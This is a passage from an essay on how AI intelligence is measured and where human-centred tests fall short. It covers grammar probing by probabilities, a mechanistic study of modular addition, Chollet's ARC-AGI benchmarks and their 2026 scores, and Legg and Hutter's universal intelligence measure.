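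The post goes further and claims that GPT-4's training task is harder than being a human. A long reply beneath it accepts that there is no human ceiling but rejects this comparison, because what a loss function would reward tells us little about what a system will learn. Some people would love to predict lottery numbers, but that does not mean they can. A model with limited resources will use them where they reduce the loss most efficiently, and factorising large numbers or predicting random writing errors is an inefficient way to do so. The reply also points out that a phone can store a 50,000-digit number, which no person can remember, without being more intelligent than its owner. It describes GPT-4 as superhuman in width because it models the writing of all humanity at once, though someone who studied one other person closely might still predict that person better.

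Many of the gains could come from fairly shallow regularities, such as which names are common on sports pages or how a particular website formats its captions. Shlegeris and colleagues similarly point out that a model has to devote some of its capacity to any feature that helps it guess the next token, including features that don't affect whether a text makes sense. They note that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 even though GPT-2 was better at prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that their result may partly reflect how much general knowledge a model can store, and that a superhuman predictor may still be poor at planning.

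GPT-2 seems to be a clear counterexample to the simple inference from skill at prediction to intelligence. It beat people at predicting text but couldn't write a sensible essay, and no one has shown that it had some other exceptional ability to make up for that. This doesn't mean that prediction is only surface statistics. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to conclude from next-token training that a model understands nothing, and also a mistake to think it understands as people do. Current models show what the paper calls functional understanding in limited areas, including reasoning in several steps. The evidence for that comes from testing models in those areas, and low perplexity alone would not establish it.

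### Asking about grammar and measuring it

However, language models have abilities that some human-style tests miss, and Millière and Rathkopf give an example in their evidence for auxiliary oversight. A linguist can test whether an English speaker has mastered subject-verb agreement by asking whether "Every child have studied" is a good sentence. A researcher can ask a language model the same question. Because the model assigns probabilities to text, the researcher can also test it without asking anything, by checking whether it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied".

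Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with probability measurements in six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The grammar tests used 735 pairs of sentences. In one version, they asked about each sentence separately and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". In another, they showed both sentences and asked which was better. They also tested whether models could predict the last word of a sentence and would prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". They worded the request for each task in three ways.

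Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted final words best when instructed to do so. Models that did better than chance at judging grammar improved when they saw both sentences side by side. In general, the less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the model's probabilities. Other researchers had already drawn sweeping negative conclusions from questions of this kind, but Hu and Levy conclude that a failure to answer them is not conclusive evidence that a model has failed to learn the grammar.

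The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this excuse doesn't apply to machines. People make slips because they are tired or distracted, and they can correct themselves given more time. A language model computes its probabilities in the same way every time, so in his view its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities may contain the relevant information even when the model can't use it to answer a question about them. Extra time also helps some models. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, where someone had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds it preferred "jars", and after more rounds it switched to "glow sticks".

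Unequal preparation, like an awkward question, can make a model seem less competent than it is. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Comparing probabilities also has limits as a test, though. People can't take it, and it shows only which of two sentences the model gives the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. Whether answering questions about grammar counts as a side demand depends on what the tester wants to know. That ability is irrelevant to whether a model has learned agreement, but a school needs it in a system that will explain mistakes to pupils. Hu and Levy's results cover only a few models from 2023 and earlier, with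 no examples in the prompts. They had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide their probabilities. Outsiders therefore can't use the more favourable measurement to look for hidden abilities unless the company lets them.

### A network that adds by turning

Mechanistic chauvinism is easiest to judge where researchers know exactly how a machine does something. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied one such case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 is 7.

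There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

By examining the network's internal numbers, the researchers worked out how it was adding. They found these steps:

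1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two numbers using school trigonometry. Writing w for 2πk/113, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and there is a similar rule for the sine. The result is the angle for a + b, as if someone had turned a dial by the first amount and then by the second.
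3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is never more than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when c is the right answer modulo 113.
4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The sum 100 + 20 shows why one frequency isn't enough. The right answer, 7, gets a cosine of 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 15 gets 0.998 at frequency 14, which is almost as good, but at frequency 35 it gets −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the totals would be 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for 15. (The real network gives them somewhat different weights.)

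Patterns seen in a network may have nothing to do with how it works, so Nanda and colleagues also interfered with it. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. This is strong evidence that the network adds in this way.

Hardly anyone adds 100 and 20 by multiplying cosines, as the network does, but its method works for every sum in its range, including those it never saw in training, so it would be odd to say that it can't add modulo 113. It would also be wrong to say that it can add in general, because it can't represent the number 5,000. Early in training, the network had memorised its examples, and its perfect training score was misleading, which shows that looking at the mechanism is often a good idea.

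Millière and Rathkopf also use this network as an example of auxiliary oversight. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding formed before the network did well on tests, because memorised answers interfered with the circuit until training removed them. To the objection that a skill so easily disrupted is simply weak, Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the circuit and see that it works, although this is easier to establish in a tiny network than in a large language model.

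Later work shows how much an observer's tools can affect their conclusions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can lead networks to add in different ways. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and their method at first seemed disordered because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had applied the mathematics of addition to a multiplication problem. An analysis suited to multiplication showed that only a few frequencies mattered and that the networks were converting multiplication into addition.

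For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This matches direct multiplication, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The networks' method was orderly, but it looked uninterpretable because people were describing it the wrong way.

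### How Millière and Rathkopf would correct the biases

Their remedy is to alternate between testing behaviour and looking inside the system. Researchers would start with a human ability and give people and models comparable instructions, examples and time. If a model failed, they would examine whether it lacked a working mechanism or had one that something else was blocking. The findings might change their idea of the ability, and therefore the next test. Researchers would disregard what the system is made of, because a rule that only brains can think would settle the question before any experiment.

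Researchers who look inside a large network can find a recognisable pattern that contributes little to what the network does, and so fall back into anthropomorphic bias. Removing frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did, is the right sort of check, but it is far harder to do thoroughly in a large model.

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Millière and Rathkopf. Katzir's argument, which predates their paper, is the closest to an opposing case. In a related position paper, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question the assumption that benchmarks made for humans are suitable for language models at all.

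Millière and Rathkopf expect that repeated testing could eventually produce categories for machine abilities that are quite unlike the human ones it started from. This could happen, and the multiplication networks are a small example, because people had to change their description to fit the machine. But people had set those networks to multiply and knew the right answers before they looked inside, so they never doubted what the task was.

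## ARC-AGI and tests chosen because people can pass them

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gave the most careful defence of human-centred tests, while accepting that they leave things out. He argued that any measure of intelligence has to start from some range of tasks, and that the range should be the human one. He put this idea into practice with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Later versions are called ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence), and their makers deliberately choose tasks that people can do.

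### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet mainly objects to earlier tests because a machine's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned something else instead. But programmers can write a skill into a machine by hand or give it far more practice than any person could get. OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

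Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His formula averages over different courses of training, but without that detail it looks like this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The scope is the set of tasks included in the average. Priors are the information about a task that the system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how much more the task demands than the training examples suggest.

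Chollet defines these last three quantities using description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. All three refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state supplies. Experience is the information about the program that the system gains in training, relative to the program's length. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing given both the system's initial state and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

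Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.6, the first scores 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 1. The first system is twice as intelligent on this task because it needed less experience to reach the same skill.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of these ideas, with a small example. A learner sees two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The next number is −0.1, which should be labelled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. If the shortest rule had also worked on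 the new number, the task would have had zero generalisation difficulty and added nothing to a learner's intelligence score.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers it as a guide to what a good test should control for, and he says that other definitions may be valid too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. A machine that starts out able to do a task gets little credit under the formula, however well it performs, but it would still be competent in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

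### Why Chollet wants a human scope

Human interests enter the formula through "value", which whoever uses the measure assigns to each task. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and zero to tasks unrelated to human experience, so a machine could master thousands of these unrelated tasks without changing its score.

He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb Everest, which is far more than evolution on the African savannah required, but could not survive on Venus. Human thought is similarly general only within limits. People can easily find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When psychologists asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. People are also good at fitting flat shapes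 together, much worse with solid ones, and practically unable to do it in four dimensions.

Chollet also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. A method can therefore be better only for some selection of problems. He admits that people don't face all possible problems equally often. The theorem therefore can't show that the human selection is the right one. He still rejects attempts, such as Legg and Hutter's, to put all intelligence on a single absolute scale.

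Chollet's most practical reason for using human tasks is that he thinks they are, for now, the only ones on which people can meaningfully check whether an intelligence test is valid. Psychologists do this by comparing test results with something people value, such as success at school. He says that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable, but he still calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

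Chollet's claim that a human-centred measure of intelligence is "necessary" seems too strong. His arguments show that a measure needs some scope and that the human one is convenient, but his own examples suggest that a wider scope would also work. People are bad at finding the longest route through a set of points, yet anyone can understand the problem, and a computer can easily add up the length of any proposed route. People can score far more tasks than they can do, but ARC uses only tasks they can do.

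### From coloured grids to small games

An ARC puzzle has the same format as the ConceptARC puzzles Mitchell used, usually with about three example pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the rule is that a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. The solver must draw the answer grid from scratch, choosing its size and colours. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but the solver has three tries.

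Chollet notes that ARC resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which people complete patterns of shapes. Since the 1960s, programmers have been able to beat tests of this sort by working out the general form of the answers themselves and writing it into a program, so the program's score reflects the programmer's ability. To prevent this, Chollet made every ARC puzzle different and kept some secret.

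A puzzle-solver also needs some assumptions about the world. Chollet tried to restrict these to "core knowledge", a short list that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. It covers four areas:

- objects, which hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- agents, which have goals and pursue them fairly efficiently
- small numbers, with simple counting, adding and comparing
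- basic geometry, such as distance, direction, and inside and outside

ARC-AGI excludes words, arrows and pictures of cats, because people have to learn what they mean. This makes the test fairer to a machine that has never lived among people, provided that it shares the four kinds of assumption. Chollet says that a machine with fewer of them would be at a disadvantage. A machine with different assumptions would be at a disadvantage too, and its low score might then be a case of auxiliary oversight.

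Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a version that replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The first level is easy, and later ones are harder and combine what the player learned earlier. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

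The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the games test, and describes it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without instructions. But the designer of each game has already decided which states count as winning, and the test software gives each model instructions saying that it is playing a game and should win. A player that pursued a different goal, such as lining up the patrols in a row, would score nothing. The games test how well a player can guess what a human designer had in mind. That skill is difficult and useful, but a player can have it without having any goals of its own.

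### Which games make it into the test

Ten members of the public try each candidate game, and the foundation considers it for the test only if at least two of them complete every level. If fewer do, the foundation returns the game to its developer, who can watch recordings to see where people got stuck. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the finished test contains 135 games.

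The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people in ten solved each game, and six or more solved many of them, but not that a typical person could solve them all. The 100% figure follows from the selection rule, so it would have been the same if the developers had started with much stranger games and discarded most of them.

The researchers left out some sessions in which people rushed through the games and gave up on the harder ones, apparently because they had misunderstood how the payments worked. This is a sensible way to measure what people can do when they try, but a model's sessions still count when it plays as if it had misunderstood the point. Buckner's complaint about inflated human standards therefore applies here in a mild form.

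*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of the whole series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing tasks this way is useful for finding abilities that machines still lack, but very poorly suited to finding abilities that machines have and people lack, because it excludes tasks that people find hard before any machine is tested on them.

### Ten tasks and two systems

In a made-up set of ten tasks, people can do the first five. System A can do four of those five and none of the others, while System B can do only one of those five but all of the others. If a test includes only the tasks people can do, A scores higher, even though B can do more of the ten tasks.

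| | Tasks 1–5 (people can do them) | Tasks 6–10 (people cannot) | Score with the filter | Score on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| System A | 4 | 0 | 80% | 40% |
| System B | 1 | 5 | 20% | 60% |

A looks four times as able as B on the filtered set, but B outperforms both A and people on the full set. The systems are the same in both comparisons, and every individual result is correct.

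Scoring on the full set also involves a choice about weights, because it counts every task equally. Suppose each task that people can do is worth h points and each of the others is worth one point. A gets 4h and B gets h + 5, so A scores higher whenever h is more than 5/3. Even someone who cares only twice as much about the tasks people can do as about the others should prefer A. These weights are the values in Chollet's formula, and the filter sets five of them to zero.

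B's five extra tasks might also be five versions of the same task. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 look for similar overlap among their own games by checking whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games are probably too alike. The same check might reduce tasks 6 to 10 in the example to a single task. B would then score two out of six (33%) and A four out of six (67%).

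The bigger difficulty is that tasks 6 to 10 are simply given in the example. In practice, a tester would have to think of them and know how to score them without being able to do them, as with the longest route. Tasks that no one has imagined would be missing from both the full set and the filtered one.

### Six months of scores

ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a player needs, on the grounds that a player who understands a game will waste few. The score for each level is the ratio of human moves to machine moves, squared. If people need 10 moves and a machine needs 100, the machine gets (10/100)², or 1%.

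When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored close to zero. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The human standard was then the second-best of ten players. By April the foundation had switched to a roughly average player among those who completed the level. Its revised table put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%, so tiny differences in score were enough to move the lead from Google to Anthropic. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which an easier human standard can't explain, so something else must also have changed.

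The next models were no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. But in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official software, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI had raised the same model's score to 38.3% by changing two settings. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. One setting preserved it, and the other summarised older material when the record of the game grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with the new settings, whereas no leading model had got past the first level on the official software.

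On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores on ARC-AGI-3 of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard software and 99.9% with software that let it use OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other software also preserves its hidden reasoning. The two scores came from different settings for how much effort the model puts in, but this explains very little of the gap, since at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard software and 98.6% with the other.

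About 36 percentage points therefore depended on how the software handled the model's memory. Playing on the Standard version is a bit like playing chess when a new person takes over before each move with only the last player's notes. Someone who lost under those conditions might still have good ideas about chess. The human players had no scratch pad, but they kept their train of thought from one key press to the next.

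ARC Prize defends the Standard version because it treats every company's model alike, and because a future general intelligence should cope with it. Both reasons are fair enough for comparing products but weaker for finding out what a model can do, since the first elephants to take the mirror test also had the same kind of equipment as other animals, and it didn't suit them. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score.

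Testers could also easily give models too much help. Researchers at Duke University built software to help models play the games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game. In another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The software had apparently contained much of the solution to the first game. Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. This seems about right, and it is why the OpenAI result is more interesting than the Duke one. The foundation had taken the Duke experiment as clear evidence that the format in which models receive the games was not limiting their scores. After the July and September results, that conclusion looks too confident, at least for OpenAI's models.

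The human standard also limits what the test can measure near the top of the scale. Using its own memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The scoring rule gives no extra credit once a machine is about 15% more efficient than the human standard, so a future model twice as efficient as Astra could not score noticeably higher. The foundation introduced the limit because a machine might find a fault in a game and finish a 20-move level in two, which would distort the average. But the limit would also apply to a two-move solution based on a brilliant idea that no person had noticed.

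The ARC-AGI series began with tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and it may now be running out of them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games in its tests have fixed goals and completely predictable rules. It is considering testing open-ended innovation in the next version. Selecting tasks that people find easy will be of little use for that, because open-ended innovation isn't easy for people either.

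### Exams that need an expert

Other prominent tests use expert knowledge as their human standard. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by specialists in many fields. ARC's tasks need no specialist knowledge, whereas no single person could answer most of these questions. Even so, each question must have a definite answer that its author already knows and other experts can check, so the exam excludes questions that no human can answer.

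In *A Definition of AGI*, also from 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take the abilities to be tested from a leading theory of human intelligence and sort them into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, working memory and hearing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. A machine would get no credit for a remarkable ability outside the ten areas.

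Choosing tasks that people can pass is a reasonable way to define human-level ability, and it is clear what such a test measures. Chollet had advised against using psychologists' lists of human abilities as a strict template for machines, partly because they might be too anthropocentric. He still defends a human scope and wants to select tasks by human standards, without assuming that a machine that can do them must have a mind with the same parts.

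### Two complaints about human tests

Some critics want researchers to stop giving human tests to machines altogether and to develop new tests specifically for AI. They argue that psychologists design intelligence and personality tests around theories of people and calibrate them on a particular human population, so a language model's score may measure something else, or nothing in particular. They add that the questions may have been in a model's training data, and that small changes in wording can alter the results.

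People who do well on Raven's matrices will probably do fairly well on other intelligence tests too. That correlation is the main reason to give people the matrices, since few of them need to complete patterns of shapes in their work. It may not hold for a language model, whose high score might predict only high scores on similar patterns. The same doubt applies to ARC, and Chollet himself recommends checking statistically whether success on a benchmark goes with success at real tasks.

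Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, argue that many supposedly human tests have almost the opposite fault, in that they have too little to do with actual humans. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks about matters such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with it 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. The official answer for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

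A model that answered as most people do would lose marks on such a test. Ying and colleagues want benchmarks to record the whole spread of human answers, including doubts and mistakes, and to compare models with that. They distinguish human-like intelligence, responding as people do, from human-level intelligence, doing as well as people by any method. The network that adds by multiplying cosines is at least human-level at its one task but not at all human-like.

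The two positions conflict less than they seem to, and a researcher could consistently hold both. Ying and colleagues want to know how closely machines resemble people, which requires human data. They exclude tasks such as proving theorems and predicting protein structure, where copying human errors would be pointless. They also exclude ARC-AGI, describing it as a test of reasoning at the level of the best human experts, which is odd because its human testers are ordinary members of the public. The critics object to drawing conclusions about a machine's mind from its score on a human test.

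Neither proposal does much about task-selection bias. Better human data would make the human standard more accurate without broadening the range of abilities it covers. Tests designed for AI could cover a broader range, but people would still choose the tasks, and would probably choose mostly things they want AI to do.

### Whether intelligence needs an audience

A more radical defence of human-centred tests is that they miss nothing, because intelligence is only what people recognise as intelligence. Alan Turing came close to this view in a 1948 report, where he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Chollet similarly says that people would not perceive a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with theirs. His examples of what people overlook include octopus camouflage, as well as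 markets and biological evolution, which adapt and achieve complicated results without striking most people as clever.

Defining intelligence as whatever people recognise as intelligence probably matches how they use the word, but it implies that a change of opinion can make an animal more intelligent. People thought gibbons were rather stupid until Beck raised the strings in 1967. Under this definition, the gibbons would have become more intelligent that year, and the earlier researchers would have been right at the time. Chollet himself says that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in other cultures and in animals, which means their judgements can be wrong.

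A defender could reply that recognition means what people would accept after careful study, which accounts for the gibbons. But this gives up most of the original claim, because present-day tests could then miss any intelligence that people have not yet studied carefully enough. The defender could still reserve the word "intelligence" for abilities that people would eventually appreciate, but that would only settle a question about vocabulary, since System B could do tasks 6 to 10 under either definition.

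## Legg and Hutter's measure over all computable environments

A tester who doesn't trust people to choose the tasks could try to include every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula. They informally defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then widened the range to all computable environments.

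Legg and Hutter define an environment as anything an agent can act on and get a response from, such as a maze or a game of chess. At each turn the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

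### The formula

Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as a sum over every environment μ in the set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A person pressing keys would also count.
- μ (mu) is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
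- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total. Chance can play a part, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's description length in a fixed programming language. The choice of language amounts to the choice of a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs.
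- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

Each environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of description. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total is finite.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments so that agents score higher, on average, for expecting simple patterns. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, for position k, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

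They accept that the razor will sometimes fail. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering yes wins each of the first twelve notes, so any sensible player says yes to the thirteenth, but that answer gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer.

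*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, the formula would need another way to weight the environments.

The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, and one that also remembers its previous move scores higher still. Looking ahead helps too. On an imaginary playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn and climbing gives none, but sliding down gives 16 times the reward for one turn of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except for an occasional random climb.

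Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low despite playing chess superbly. Chess is in the set E, but it has a tiny weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. If chess took 300 bits more to describe than the coin game (an invented figure), a perfect record at chess would count for 2^300 times less than a perfect record at guessing coins. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result for Deep Blue, because they want to measure general intelligence. But a machine whose only skill was an alien competence at something equally complicated would also score very low, so a competence can be included in the test and still have almost no effect on the score.

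AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each a starting probability based on its description length, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because there is no general way to calculate description lengths.

### The same two agents in two languages

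Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, an agent earns reward by pressing a different button from last time. In the second, it must find its way through a maze. In the tester's chosen language, the button game takes 3 bits to describe and the maze takes 10. These lengths are unrealistically short, to keep the numbers manageable. The button game's weight is 2^(−3), or 0.125, and the maze's is 2^(−10), or about 0.001.

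One agent, the switcher, has an expected reward of 0.9 in the button game and 0.1 in the maze. A second agent, the navigator, has the reverse. The switcher's score is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.00098, or 0.1126, and the navigator's is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.00098, or 0.0134.

If the tester uses a different language, with a short command for mazes but no short way to describe alternating buttons, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the button game takes 10.

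| | Reward in button game | Reward in maze | Score in first language | Score in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1126 | 0.0134 |
| Navigator | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0134 | 0.1126 |

The switcher was about eight times as intelligent as the navigator and is now about eight times less intelligent, though neither agent has changed.

A well-known theorem limits this effect but does not rule it out. Any general-purpose language can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits matter little in a description a million bits long. But each extra bit halves the weight, so the 7-bit difference in the example changes a weight by a factor of 128, which is easily enough to reverse a ranking.

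Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest limiting the choice to simple machines, and they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents that cope with many kinds of environment. Their expectation seems plausible for an agent that is good at nearly everything, since it would do well under most weightings. It seems less plausible for an agent with one unusual, specialised talent, because its score could depend heavily on the weight given to the few environments where that talent helps.

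### Leike and Hutter's result

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable change of language can put AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the original measure, almost at the bottom of the scale.

One of their proofs changes the language that determines AIXI's initial beliefs, while leaving the measure alone. It works roughly like this:

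1. Pick any rule of behaviour that a program can carry out, such as always doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but pays no reward ever again once the agent breaks it.
3. Choose a language in which this environment has a very short description, so that AIXI starts out thinking it very likely.

AIXI will then follow the rule unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the threatening environment looks exactly like the normal one to an agent that obeys. Leike and Hutter give the example of a rule that correctly predicts only every third digit in a string of 0s and 1s. AIXI could get stuck with this rule and be right a third of the time, whereas random guessing would be right half the time.

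The other proof changes the measure instead of AIXI. Suppose that 99% of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a language under which its score is as close to the highest possible as one likes.

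Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". A defender could fairly object that nobody would choose such languages except to prove a theorem, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a language natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this by looking at how easily machines simulate each other. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when the translator between them was short, and looked for the machines where this process would spend most of its time, but he found no stable answer.

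Another suggestion is to allow only languages with short translators to and from some standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. This restriction also may not exclude the troublesome languages. Leike and Hutter calculate that the translator for such a language need not be much longer than the description of the rule the language enforces, and a rule like "do nothing" has a very short description.

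The result makes it harder to claim that the formula has removed human interests from the measure. People no longer choose which tasks to include, but they still choose the reference language, which determines how much weight each task gets. Everyday programming languages have short commands for operations that their designers expected people to need. If a tester used one of these languages as the reference, environments built from those operations would get extra weight, even if the tester did not intend to favour them.

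### Why equal weights are no help

Counting all problems in some large finite set equally, to avoid favouring simple environments, would leave the measure unable to rank methods. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that with equal weights, no method beats any other on average. Chollet used this theorem to argue for a human range of tasks.

For example, a program might have to predict the third digit of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s from the first two. There are eight such strings. A program that predicts the second digit will repeat is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that predicts it will change is right for the other four. Any other program would also be right for four of the eight, because each possible pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

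Suppose instead that the two simplest strings, 000 and 111, count three times as much as the others, so the total weight is 12. The program that predicts repetition now scores 8 and its rival scores 4, and the difference is due entirely to the weighting.

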